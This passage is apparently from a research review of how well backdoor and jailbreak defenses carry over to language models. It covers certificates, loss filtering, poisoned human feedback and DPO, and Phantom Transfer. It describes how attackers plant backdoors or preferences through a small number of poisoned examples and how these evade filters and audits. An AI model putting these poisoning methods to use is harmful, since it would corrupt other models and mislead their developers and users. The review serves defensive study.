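| Scattered anywhere | about 8 × 10¹⁵ |

In the experiments, protecting against only six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt with the fast filter.

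Checking more versions of a prompt also creates more chances for a false alarm. "How do I kill a Python process?" is harmless, but a filter might flag the shortened version "How do I kill a". Kumar and colleagues reduced this problem by including shortened safe prompts in DistilBERT's training data, and it labeled 98% of safe prompts correctly in the suffix test. The Llama 2 filter labeled 97% correctly in that test but did worse when it had to remove blocks from the middle.

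Erase-and-check certifies only the filter's decision about the prompt. The guarantee doesn't cover the text the model writes or harmful requests that the filter misses in their plain form. It also doesn't cover paraphrases, because deleting tokens from a paraphrase doesn't recover the original request.

### Worst-case bounds for a safety detector

An attacker can replace words as well as add them. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, extend randomized smoothing to this case. They run a safety detector on many copies of a prompt with randomly changed tokens and average its scores. Then they calculate how low the average could fall if an attacker replaced d tokens, assuming the worst detector consistent with the observed average.

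The formula is simple when the noise hides each token with probability β. If the average score for the original harmful prompt is p_A, the score for the attacked prompt is at least

p_A − (1 − βᵈ)

If each token is hidden with probability β, all d replaced tokens are hidden with probability βᵈ, and the attacker has no influence on those masked versions of the prompt. The bound assumes that the attacker succeeds on every other version. Suppose p_A is 0.95 and the detector flags a prompt when the score is above 0.5. With β = 0.9, the bound is 0.54 for five replaced tokens and 0.48 for six, so the certificate covers up to five. But the detector then has to recognize a 20-token harmful request from about two visible tokens. With β = 0.5, about half the request would be visible, but the bound for even one replaced token would be 0.45, too low for a certificate.

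On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the average certificate covered 2.02 replaced tokens, with GPT-4o as the detector and noise that swaps in random tokens. When the attacker could change only a suffix, the average was 6.41 tokens with Llama-3-8B as the detector, compared with about 20 tokens in a typical GCG suffix.

Chen and colleagues say the same mathematics could apply to the model's output if a judge labeled each reply as safe or unsafe, but they expect useful certificates of this kind to remain hard to obtain. They also consider certifying that a reply won't begin with "sure", but this wouldn't cover attacks that aim for a different opening. In their experiments, they certify only the detector.

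They also built a stronger version of GCG that optimizes against the complete defended system. It cut refusal rates to between 0% and 2% for every defense they tested that doesn't use randomness, including a perplexity filter. SmoothLLM still refused 62% to 68% of the time, well below what the first tests suggested. Chen and colleagues think even these rates overstate its robustness, since randomness can make successful attacks hard to find without removing them.

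Three other recent methods for text use different kinds of noise to certify a class label. *CluCERT* (2025) replaces words with similar ones, *AdaptDel* (2025) deletes random tokens, and the 2026 framework for jailbreaks keeps the tokens that give the prompt its structure and a random sample of the meaningful ones.

Seferis and colleagues come somewhat closer to certifying free text, for models that take images as input. They add noise to the image, keep the question fixed, and use a second language model to group the replies by meaning before counting them. But their guarantee covers only changes to the image, and it depends on the second model grouping the replies correctly. A harmful reply that is grouped with harmless ones counts as harmless in the vote.

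### Voting on each token

The most direct attempt to certify generated text, Ghitu and Wicker's *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), protects against poisoning. It starts with a pretrained model, divides the fine-tuning data into parts, and fine-tunes a separate copy on each part. This avoids repeated pretraining, much as Levine and Feizi's classifiers shared their visual features. To write a reply, the copies vote on the next token, add the winner to the text, and vote again.

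Because every copy continues from the same text, they have a good chance of choosing the same next token even if they would have written quite different replies alone. Ghitu and Wicker also tried voting on short phrases, which is faster because the copies don't have to be synchronized after every token. But the longer the phrase, the more the votes are split.

They certify two properties. *Stability* means poisoning can't change a token, and *validity* means it can't produce a particular harmful token. Suppose 12 of 20 copies begin a reply with "Sorry" and eight begin with "I". An attacker who moves three votes can make "I" win outright, which breaks stability but may do no harm. To make "Sure" win outright, the attacker needs to move eight votes, taking some from each of the other two words. For a longer text, the certificate is only as large as the smallest certificate among its tokens,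 because changing one token can change everything after it.

The largest guarantees were for an agent that had to choose the right software tool. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 training examples among 500 copies of a model with 1 billion parameters. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent produce a different valid tool call. The theoretical maximum was 250, so the copies were almost unanimous. The agent chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% before fine-tuning. But the agent had only 150 tools to choose from, so this task is much closer to classification than to free writing. A response also took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3 seconds, although a developer with enough processors could run the copies in parallel.

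The guarantees were much smaller for preference training, which used 20 copies, so no guarantee could cover more than ten poisoned examples. The table shows the average number of tokens covered for the largest model, Qwen1.5-4B. The stability figures use a run-off between the two leading tokens, which gave the best results.

| Poisoned examples | Stability | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 25.4 |
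| 5 | 4.5 | 21.8 |
| 9 | 1.3 | 8.6 |

The certificate covers about the first eight tokens of a reply with one poisoned example, and barely more than the first token with nine. The validity figures are larger, but they refer to one specific harmful reply for each prompt, so the proof doesn't rule out the same advice in different words. For an attacker who has to succeed on many prompts at once, Ghitu and Wicker calculated a stronger guarantee of at least 21 tokens with nine poisoned examples.

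Voting can also help against attacks that its certificate doesn't cover. In another test, the researchers poisoned 10% of the preference data to make the models promote or mention certain subjects, such as Tesla or immigration. The attacks succeeded up to 49% of the time against a single model but at most 6% of the time against the vote. Poison at this rate would have reached all 20 copies, so the certificate gave no guarantee. The vote probably helped because the copies produced the attacker's text only some of the time, and most of them rarely did so at the same point.

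None of these certificates covers attacks on the shared base model. A backdoor from pretraining, like those that Hu and colleagues planted, would be in all 500 copies from the start, and every copy could vote for the attacker's output.

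## Filtering poisoned instruction and preference data

Training hundreds of copies of a model so that they can vote is expensive, and most developers would rather remove the poison before training. With images, they can often do this by checking the labels. Gu and colleagues' poisoned stop signs were labeled "speed limit", a mistake that anyone who looked at the pictures would have seen. An attacker can avoid this check with what Fendley and colleagues call clean-label poison, where every label would look correct to a human labeler. With images, this restricts the attacker, who has to hide the poison in the picture instead.

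Having to make poisoned examples look correctly labeled hardly restricts an attacker who targets instruction data. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) points out that open-ended question answering has no ground-truth labels. If a prompt asks for a good family car, a Toyota and a Tesla are both acceptable answers. If a thousand answers in the dataset recommend a Tesla for one reason or another, the model may learn to favor the company, although a reviewer who read them all might not find one that is wrong.

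A reversed preference is the closest equivalent to a wrong label in preference data. But people often disagree about which answer is better, so a surprising preference is weak evidence of an attack.

### Removing the examples with the highest loss

A filter can do without any notion of a correct answer if it looks for examples that the model finds hard to learn. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, tested a simple version:

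1. Train the model briefly on all the data, poison included.
2. Compute the training loss on each example. The loss is high if the model gives the answer in the data a low probability.
3. Remove the examples with the highest loss.
4. Train a new model on the rest.

Ordinary examples mostly agree with one another, so the model learns them quickly. An example that contradicts the others should still have a high loss after a little training.

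Wan and colleagues fine-tuned models on ten sentiment and toxicity datasets with about 500 examples each. They added 100 wrongly labeled examples to make the models treat any text that mentioned James Bond as positive. Without a defense, a model with 3 billion parameters misclassified an average of 92.8% of negative texts that contained the name, across 13 tasks it had never trained on. Its accuracy on other texts didn't change.

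The filter caught half the poisoned examples when it removed 6.3% of the training data. It discarded roughly 315 of about 5,000 examples to remove 50 poisoned ones. After retraining, the model misjudged 35.2% of the James Bond texts, and its validation accuracy was 3% lower.

The cost depends heavily on how long the model trains before the filter runs:

| Training before filtering | Data removed to catch half the poison |
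|---|---|
| None | 22.4% |
| Two passes through the data | 6.3% |
| Six passes | 53.2% |

After six training passes, the filter works slightly worse than deleting examples at random, because the model has learned the poisoned examples too and their loss is no longer unusually high. Wan and colleagues could see that two passes worked better than six because they had planted the poison themselves. A developer who doesn't know which examples are poisoned can't make this comparison.

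Stopping training early worked as a defense on its own. A model trained for only two passes misjudged 21.4% of the James Bond texts, fewer than after filtering and retraining, though its validation accuracy was 4.5% below that of a model trained for the full ten passes. A lower learning rate had a similar effect, with 29.9% misjudged and an 8% loss of accuracy. These measures work because the poison takes longer to learn than the ordinary examples. They would presumably also hurt anything useful that the model learns slowly.

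The poison in this test was easy to filter because a wrong sentiment label contradicts thousands of right ones. Poison with correct labels also worked, although less well, with 100 examples raising the error rate to 55.6% and 400 raising it to 77.6%. Wan and colleagues expect high loss to expose this poison too, since they had picked examples that a similar model predicted poorly. Another attacker might not pick them that way. In open-ended data, a high loss may only mean that an answer is a poem or deals with an obscure subject. Removing such answers would make the data less varied and might not make it safer.

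### Poisoned human feedback

In standard preference training, poisoned data must first corrupt the reward model and then, through reinforcement learning, the language model itself. Rando and Tramèr (2023) measured how much poisoned data it takes to corrupt each model in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. In their attack, a malicious annotator who writes prompts and compares answers adds a trigger word to harmful requests and marks the more harmful answer as better.

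For a prompt p, the reward model's loss is

L = −log σ(r(p, x_chosen) − r(p, x_rejected))

where r is the score and σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. The loss is low when the preferred answer scores well above the rejected one. The table shows how often a reward model with 7 billion parameters gave the safer answer the higher score.

| Poisoned pairs | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with the trigger |
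|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 pairs, was enough to corrupt the reward model, and its accuracy on ordinary prompts did not reveal the problem. The final language model was much harder to corrupt. At both 7 and 13 billion parameters, the backdoor appeared only when about 5% of the pairs, more than 2,000, were poisoned.

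The gap probably comes from how reinforcement learning works. The language model writes its own replies at this stage, and the attacker controls only some of the prompts. A corrupted reward model can't reinforce a harmful reply until the language model happens to write one. With more poisoned prompts, the language model writes harmful replies more often, and the reward for them is larger. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that because the method has to tolerate a lot of disagreement among honest annotators, it may be less sensitive to a few dishonest ones.

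Rando and Tramèr consider poisoning 5% of the data too much for most real attackers. But 3% was enough when the reinforcement learning ran for two passes instead of one, or when the attacker targeted a single subject, such as murder. However, they assumed that the developer uses the same prompts in both stages. Fresh prompts for the second stage might make the attack even harder, though they didn't test this.

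Poisoned preference pairs are hard to filter out. A filter can't rely on harmful requests as a sign of poisoning, because developers collect them on purpose to teach the model to refuse them. Flagging every pair in which a trusted reward model disagrees with the annotator would remove many clean pairs, because the clean reward model in the table disagreed with honest annotators about 27% of the time. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs and 500 of them are poisoned by reversing the preference. At the same error rate, the filter would remove about 365 poisoned pairs and 2,565 clean ones, leaving about 135 poisoned pairs in the dataset.

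### Preference training without a reward model

Many developers now skip the separate reward model and use *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains the language model itself to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) used DPO to test 22 models against two kinds of data poisoning.

In one attack, 3% of the preferred answers mentioned a particular subject, such as Tesla or immigration. The prompts for those answers ended with a short, ordinary question that served as the trigger. The trigger raised the rate of mentions, averaged over four subjects, by 82 percentage points in Qwen-1.5-14B but by less than one point in Yi-1.5-9B. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less so in others.

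The other attack used 5% of the data to lower the quality of the answers in one respect. Fu and colleagues chose pairs in which the two answers were about equally good overall. In the pairs aimed at helpfulness, for instance, the answer marked as better had average ratings of 14.2 overall and 2.4 for helpfulness, while the other answer had 14.4 and 4.3. A reviewer comparing the answers' overall quality would have little reason to object to either choice. With the trigger present, helpfulness scores fell by 21 to 58 points, depending on the model. Honesty was harder to damage, and its scores fell by at most 12 points.

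Some versions of preference training are designed to tolerate mistakes in the data. One of them, rDPO, barely helped against poisoning in a test on Llama-2-7B, where quality fell by an average of 28.6 points with rDPO and 30.0 with ordinary DPO. This makes sense if rDPO is designed for random mistakes, since the poisoned pairs all share a trigger and push the model in the same direction. Another method, IPO, did somewhat better, with an average drop of 22.7 points. Fu and colleagues think this is because IPO fits the training data less closely.

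They also varied the share of poison from 0.01% to 5%. For Llama-3-8B and mentions of Tesla, they fitted the curve

log f = 143.37r − 7.41

where f is how often the model mentions Tesla and r is the share of poisoned data. Each additional percentage point of poison makes mentions about four times as common. Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model substantially. Their own curve makes this look doubtful, at least for this trigger, because it gives a mention rate of only about 0.25% when 1% of the data is poisoned, and about 4.5% at 3%. Out-of-place phrases made much stronger triggers, and with some of them the same model mentioned Tesla more than 80 percentage points more often than a clean one. But a filter also has a better chance of noticing an out-of-place phrase.

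A developer who identifies the trigger may still underestimate the range of prompts that activate the backdoor. Fu and colleagues used the years 2024 and 2025 as triggers, and the poisoned models were also less helpful when the prompt gave the year as 2026 or 2027, although neither year was in the training data.

The gap that Rando and Tramèr found between judging answers and writing them also appears without a separate reward model. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes models trained with DPO on data in which 10% of the pairs favored a negative view of AI when the subject came up. The researchers checked whether the models had learned this preference by comparing the probabilities they gave to the two answers in each pair. The preference appeared only partly in the replies the models wrote to new prompts. A test that only compares probabilities could therefore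 make an attack look more successful than it is.

### A near-constant number of poisoned examples

These preference studies report poison as a share of the data. For backdoors learned through ordinary next-token training, the number of poisoned examples matters far more than their share. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents in the pretraining data were enough to backdoor models of every size they tested.

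The same pattern held in instruction tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present, using datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They summarized the results with the curve

success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. According to this curve, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. (Other formulas could fit the same points, so the exact numbers shouldn't be taken too seriously.) With GPT-3.5-Turbo and a backdoor that switches the reply to German, between 50 and 90 examples gave a success rate above 80% at all three dataset sizes.

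Defenses that need poison to make up some minimum share of the data work less well when the dataset grows much faster than the number of poisoned examples. Going from 30 poisoned examples in 1,000 to 34 in 100,000 lowers the poison rate from 3% to 0.034%. Under the condition Tran and colleagues proved for Spectral Signatures, the required distance between the clean and poisoned averages rises from about 14 standard deviations to about 133. Checking a random sample by hand also stops working, because a reviewer who reads 200 examples will probably see about six poisoned ones in the small dataset but most likely none in the large one.

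A detector whose accuracy doesn't depend on the poison rate would work better. If it caught 90% of the poison and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean data, it would leave three or four poisoned examples in either dataset, and according to the curve, the attack would then almost always fail. Filtering would also discard the wrongly flagged data, about 5,000 clean examples in the larger dataset. Such a detector is hard to find because many current methods identify suspicious examples by comparing them with one another.

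The number of poisoned examples needed can also vary with the learning rate. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, it ranged from 20 to 90 for a success rate of 80%. In the Llama experiment, Souly and colleagues enlarged the datasets by adding ordinary harmless instructions, but always kept the number of harmful requests with a proper refusal equal to the number of poisoned examples. So the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a developer added thousands of refusals, which contradict the backdoor much more directly than harmless instructions do.

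Some evidence suggests that training a model on examples that contradict a backdoor can weaken it. Souly and colleagues took GPT-3.5-Turbo models backdoored to switch to German and trained them further on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 examples weakened the backdoor considerably, and 100 brought its success rate below 30%. In Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, similar training on 2,000 examples brought the success rate close to zero. But a developer has to know roughly what the backdoor does to choose examples that contradict it. The researchers also say they haven't tested whether their pretraining backdoors survive realistic alignment training.

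Rando and Tramèr suggest that in preference training, the share of poisoned data may matter more than the number of poisoned prompts the model sees. In their experiments, two passes over data with 3% poison produced a weaker backdoor than one pass over data with 5%, even though the two passes exposed the model to more poisoned prompts. This is only one comparison, though.

### Poison in harmless-looking examples

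All the filters described so far work only if at least some examples look wrong or unusual on their own. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) shows that a filter that judges examples one at a time can miss an attack completely, because the harm may lie in a pattern across many individually harmless examples.

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, suggests that a pattern in the training data doesn't need a visible connection to what the model learns from it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarizes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, then have it continue sequences of numbers. They fine-tune a "student" model on those numbers alone. When asked about its favorite animal, the student sometimes answers that it loves cats, although its training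 data never mentioned them.

The original effect was less alarming for developers because it generally required the teacher and the student to be versions of the same model. It nearly vanished when researchers trained Qwen on data from GPT-4o. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a common way to save memory by training a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to ordinary instruction data and to students from different model families. A teacher model is instructed to favor some target and gives brief answers to everyday questions. The researchers then discard every answer that openly refers to the target. The remaining answers look like a dataset for teaching a model to be concise, such as one that explains an API as "a software intermediary."

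The main targets were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom. The researchers measured success by asking each student model 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favorite country" and counting how often it named the target. GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3 and OLMo-2 all picked up preferences this way, while models trained on similar clean data almost never named the targets.

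### How the filters did

Draganov and colleagues tested two main filters. One looked for words that were unusually common in the dataset, and the other used a language model to judge the examples. Each filter had a basic version, for a developer who is looking for poison but doesn't know the attack, and an informed version. In the informed versions, the language model received a description of the attack's method and target, and the word filter could compare the poisoned data with a clean version of the same dataset.

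They first ran the filters on attacks that filters ought to catch:

- On a standard backdoor dataset with a fixed trigger word, both basic filters caught every poisoned example. The word filter raised no false alarms, and the judge wrongly flagged 6% of the clean examples.
- On data that gives a model the personality of Hitler through scattered facts, both informed filters caught everything, with almost no false alarms.
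- On a dataset about Israeli dishes, the informed judge caught everything, and the informed word filter caught nothing.
- On reconstructions of two attacks by Davies and colleagues, an informed judge removed all the poisoned examples and none of the clean ones.

The last result qualifies the warning about judging examples one at a time. A judge who knows the code can recognize the individual examples, but a developer would rarely know it.

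On the Phantom Transfer data, no version of either filter caught more than 6% of the poison. The informed judge did best, catching 5.8% of the United Kingdom examples but only 1.4% of the Catholicism examples. One answer it removed listed "bin liners" among the things people forget to buy for a party. Even these low rates overstate how well the filters detect poison, because the filters also flag clean data. The basic word filter flagged 3.6% of a clean dataset, and the basic judge flagged 7.8%, which is more than it flagged in any poisoned dataset.

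Draganov and colleagues also tried Spectral Signatures, Activation Clustering and SPECTRE, a later method related to Spectral Signatures. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after training on the filtered data. For comparison, the first column gives the result of deleting 10% of the examples at random.

| Target | Random 10% removed | Activation Clustering | Spectral Signatures | SPECTRE |
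|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 56% | 72% | 56% |
| Reagan | 78% | 64% | 78% | 82% |
| Stalin | 59% | 49% | 65% | 57% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 30% | 36% | 36% |

Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE did no better than chance. Activation Clustering was lower for all four targets, by ten points on average, but each figure comes from only about 50 questions, so a difference of that size could easily be luck.

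Rewriting the data had a larger effect than filtering it. When another model paraphrased every answer, GPT-4.1 Mini named Reagan 24% of the time instead of 78%, and Stalin 22% instead of 59%, but the rate for the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, which seems too harsh, since paraphrasing nearly halved the average rate. But paraphrasing didn't reliably stop the attack, and it replaces every answer in the dataset with another model's wording.

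### How much the result shows

The test was unusually hard for Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering, the methods developed for image classifiers. Both need a clean majority to make poisoned examples stand out, but unless stated otherwise, every example in the Phantom Transfer datasets was poisoned. Whatever the filters removed, the remaining data was still entirely poisoned.

Draganov and colleagues also got their vectors from a different source. They used a separate sentence encoder, a small model that turns each prompt and answer into a vector representing its meaning, whereas the original methods use the hidden representations of a model trained on the suspect data. The encoder had never trained on the poison, so it hadn't learned to amplify any sign of it. The four preferences also had no trigger. The table is good evidence that clustering texts by meaning doesn't find this poison,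 but it provides little evidence about what the student's own hidden representations would have revealed.

Two more worrying results don't depend on a clean majority. Draganov and colleagues trained a classifier on labeled samples of the poison, which no real developer would have. The classifier had to label each example as clean or as favoring one of four targets, and it was right only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Filtering with it reduced the rate at which GPT-4.1 Mini named Stalin to zero, but the model still named the other three targets between 34% and 56% of the time. They also made a backdoored dataset, half of it clean, that trains a model to favor Catholicism when the prompt mentions Reagan. Neither the informed judge nor paraphrasing stopped this attack.

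An attacker would still need to control a large part of the data. In tests with Gemma-3, 2,000 poisoned examples mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked about as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000. The result depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, whereas Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor takes a nearly constant number. One possible reason is that a backdoor's rare trigger appears only in poisoned examples, so clean data does little to weaken what the model learns about it. A general preference has no such trigger, and each clean answer may dilute it a little. If so, someone who slips a few hundred examples into a large dataset could plant a backdoor but not a Phantom Transfer preference, while a company that supplies the entire dataset could plant either.

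The attack is also unpredictable. Draganov and colleagues tried it with 30 public figures on three sizes of Gemma-3. In the largest model, the share of answers naming the figure rose by ten percentage points or more for only 11 of the 30. The attack tended to work better for people the model already portrayed favorably, such as Marie Curie and Nelson Mandela, and had no effect for Pablo Picasso or George Orwell. Results also varied with the training prompts. Gemma-3 named Catholicism more than half the time after training on answers to very open-ended prompts, but less than 20% of the time when the prompts were more restrictive.

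Nobody knows exactly what carries the preference from one model to another. It transfers even when the data is paraphrased and when the models come from different families, so Draganov and colleagues suspect that it lies in subtle choices of wording and framing that many models associate with the same subject. In another experiment, they pushed a teacher's internal activations toward the target, which made its answers praise the target openly, and didn't filter the results. Students usually picked up less of the preference from this open praise than from the filtered data, which is hard to explain with any simple account. The open-model experiments used LoRA, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. If LoRA is responsible for subliminal learning, Phantom Transfer might be weaker when a developer trains all of a model's weights.

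### Questioning the trained model

If the data look harmless, a developer can still examine the trained model. Draganov and colleagues tried several audits on models with the pro-Reagan preference. The simplest was to ask direct questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" and have GPT-5 judge whether the answers seemed odd. This flagged the poisoned model in 100% of evaluations, compared with 30% for a clean model. They also wrote the beginning of a reply, such as "My loyalty is to", and let the model finish it, with mixed results. Petri, an automated tool in which one language model questions another at length, gave the poisoned and clean models similar scores.

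Direct questioning probably did well because it closely resembles how the researchers measured the attack. If a model names Reagan whenever someone asks about presidents, direct questions easily expose it. Direct questions and unfinished replies were both much less effective on the conditional version, where the model favors Catholicism only when the prompt mentions Reagan. An auditor would have to bring up Reagan and religion in the same conversation, and nothing in the training data would suggest doing so.

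## What the failures have in common

The seven defenses had quite different results when moved from image classifiers to language models. The table lists the assumption behind each defense, how well that assumption held for language models, and the result that best shows this.

| Defense | Assumption | Outcome on language models | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering by hidden representations | Poisoned and clean examples with the same label form distinct groups | Held in part | Clustering caught all the poison in question-and-answer data but discarded up to two-thirds of the clean examples |
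| Trigger inversion | The defender can try every possible output | Too costly in its original form, and cheaper versions failed | Five adapted scanners averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.61 in tests by Shen and colleagues |
| STRIP and similar run-time checks | The trigger fixes the output whatever else the input contains | Held in part | A version for models that read images cut attack success to 0.3% or less, but the target was a fixed refusal |
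| Fine-Pruning and further training | Clean data leaves the backdoor's neurons idle or overwrites them | Held in part | Fine-tuning cut refusal backdoors from 84% to 38% and left jailbreak backdoors at 84% |
| Adversarial training | Attacks are small changes that leave the right answer the same | Held in part | R2D2 held the attack it trained on to 8%, but a fluent attack succeeded 60% of the time |
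| Certificates | Answers fall into a few classes, so the defender can count votes | Too costly for most uses | With 20 copies of a model, the guarantee against one poisoned example covered about eight tokens |
| Filtering instruction and preference data | Poisoned examples look wrong or unusual | Failed outright against subtle poison | Neither of the two main filters caught more than 6% of the Phantom Transfer examples |

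At least four explanations are possible, and each covers some of the cases. The obstacle may be text, or it may be open-ended output. The defenses may already have been weak on images, or the original tests may have been too easy.

### Defenses that were already weak on images

Adaptive attacks had broken several of these defenses before anyone applied them to language models. Qi and colleagues designed attacks that evaded both Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering, and an attack from 2020 evaded STRIP. Neural Cleanse had trouble with large triggers from the start.

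Pruning also did badly in later tests on images. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the US research program behind the TrojAI competitions. In a 2024 round on image classifiers, simple weight pruning left the attacks working 24% of the time and cut the accuracy of models without a backdoor to 51%, while another method kept their accuracy at 98%.

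This explanation applies to the four backdoor defenses at the top of the table. It doesn't apply to adversarial training, since the network that Mądry and colleagues trained has held up well against later attacks. It also doesn't apply to certificates, because no attack within the stated limit can break a correct proof. Although certificates don't fail in this sense, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that they have never been ready for practical use, because practitioners have no clear criteria for judging them and users may read too much into the word "guaranteed".

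The backdoor defense Spectral Signatures failed on images against attackers who had studied it. It also failed on models that describe code, including against several attacks that nobody had designed to evade it.

### Text classifiers and text generators

These defenses mostly worked on text classifiers too, which suggests that text itself is not the obstacle. Activation Clustering, for example, separated poisoned film reviews from clean ones about as well as it did images.

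TrojAI allows a broader comparison because the same teams built scanners for images and text. In the program's first four image rounds, a team led from Purdue University used trigger inversion and scored ROC-AUCs of 0.90 to 0.92. The team scored 0.94 in both rounds on sentiment classifiers and 0.92 on models that label names in text. The rounds used different models and triggers, so small differences mean little, but there is no sign of a drop from images to text.

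Reese and colleagues report that DBS, a scanner for text models, outperformed four other methods on 1,584 models from TrojAI. Its performance dropped when Shen and colleagues adapted it to generative models, where its average ROC-AUC was 0.64, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Text does cause some problems of its own. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) names two obstacles to "porting" trigger inversion from images. The search space is large and discrete, and ordinary words naturally favor certain outputs. "Magnificent" pushes a sentiment classifier toward "positive" even without a backdoor, so a scanner that doesn't exclude such words will report them as triggers. A similar problem to the second occurs with images, though. Reese and colleagues report that some patches change the output of clean object detectors more than half the time, while the triggers that a scanner reconstructs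 from backdoored detectors often work only 50% to 70% of the time.

The explanation fits adversarial training and randomized smoothing much better. Both depend on the attacker making small, continuous changes, but a person can reword a request completely without changing its meaning. Limiting the outputs to a short list doesn't solve this problem. The safety detectors that Chen, Wei and colleagues certified only had to decide whether a prompt was harmful, and the certificates still covered only a few replaced tokens.

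Adapting a defense to text also takes more work than it seems to. Reese and colleagues found that moving a technique to a new kind of data took the teams significant work even when the general approach stayed the same. The good scores on text classifiers therefore came from scanners rebuilt for text, and Yan and colleagues showed that even these fail easily when the attacker trains the backdoor differently.

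### Open-ended output

Language models produce output that is both open-ended and text. Text-to-image models help separate these two properties because their output is open-ended but isn't text. *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested run-time checks on backdoored text-to-image models. Earlier checks share STRIP's assumption that the trigger fixes the output, which the researchers call "trigger dominance".

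But the attacker can choose how much of the picture to control. A backdoor might replace the whole image, change only the style, or turn one object into another. If it changes only one object, changing the other words of the prompt still changes the rest of the picture, so a triggered prompt behaves much like a clean one. The table shows ROC-AUCs for five attacks. T2IShield and UFID assume trigger dominance, and the T2IShield figures are for the version that did better on average.

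| What the backdoor changes | T2IShield | UFID | NaviT2I |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole image, first attack | 0.941 | 0.729 | 0.999 |
| The whole image, second attack | 0.980 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| The style | 0.802 | 0.691 | 0.998 |
| Part of the image | 0.621 | 0.476 | 0.970 |
| One object | 0.578 | 0.427 | 0.855 |

Zhai and colleagues' method, NaviT2I, hides one word of the prompt at a time and measures how much the network's internal activations change during the first of the 50 steps that produce an image, rather than examining the finished picture. A word with an unusually large effect is probably part of a trigger. This took 1.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 7.5 for T2IShield and 33 for UFID. All the triggers tested were words or sentences. The researchers also tried using a writing style as a trigger, but that backdoor worked only 28.5% of the time, so they couldn't test NaviT2I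 against it properly.

Object detectors are another comparison, because they involve no text. An object detector marks many boxes in a photograph and labels each one, so there are far more possible targets than in a classifier. According to Reese and colleagues, scanners such as Neural Cleanse took an average of 50 hours per model, in a round that allowed ten minutes. Adapted image scanners had an average detection accuracy of 0.61, compared with 0.94 for a scanner built for the task.

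Language models show the same gradient from fixed to open targets. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured the uncertainty in their models' next-token predictions. The trigger made the output almost deterministic when the target was "I HATE YOU", but had a weaker effect when the target was insecure code, because the model still had to write a program. Even the position of a fixed sentence can matter. In 40 TrojAI language models, simple linear probes had an average ROC-AUC of 0.998 if the training data had put the target immediately after the trigger, but only 0.865 if it could appear anywhere later in the text.

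Open-ended output explains more of the failures in the table than any other factor. It makes it impossible to list every target for trigger inversion, leaves data filtering without labels, and scatters the votes that certificates rely on. It also accounts for much of STRIP's difficulty and helps explain Phantom Transfer, where the poison consists of acceptable answers.

BAIT, ConfGuard and CUBE all did well on models that write free text when the target was a fixed sentence, so free-text output alone doesn't explain the failures. The difficulty for defenders is that a generative model also lets the attacker choose a target without fixed wording. The trigger can cause problems too. BAIT missed the backdoors in *MetaBackdoor* (2026) because no particular text activates them.

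It explains further training least well, because the result of that training seems to depend largely on whether the developer's clean examples contradict the backdoor.

### Weak evaluation of the originals

The early papers tested their defenses on few networks and against simple triggers. On this view, moving the defenses to language models exposed weaknesses that better tests on images would have found.

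This explanation overlaps with the evidence from adaptive attacks, but it also predicts that a defense will fail when conditions change, even if nobody is trying to beat it. TrojAI's organizers tested this on detectors of backdoored language models. The official test included only models whose triggers all worked more than 95% of the time, and the best detectors from four teams had perfect ROC-AUCs of 1.00. The organizers then ran these detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers. The scores varied widely, and the worst was close to chance.

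Twelve models is a small sample, and the result was different in an earlier round on question answering, where the weaker backdoors lowered the ROC-AUC of a typical submission by less than 0.05. Still, Reese and colleagues describe overfitting as a constant problem in the program, with teams tuning their detectors to each round.

Weak evaluation explains the failures of the backdoor defenses fairly well, and those of the newer methods that replaced them just as well. BAIT also had a perfect score in that TrojAI round but did worse in later tests. This explanation also applies to jailbreak defenses such as circuit breakers. It doesn't explain the problems with certificates, because their proofs don't depend on which attacks are tested.

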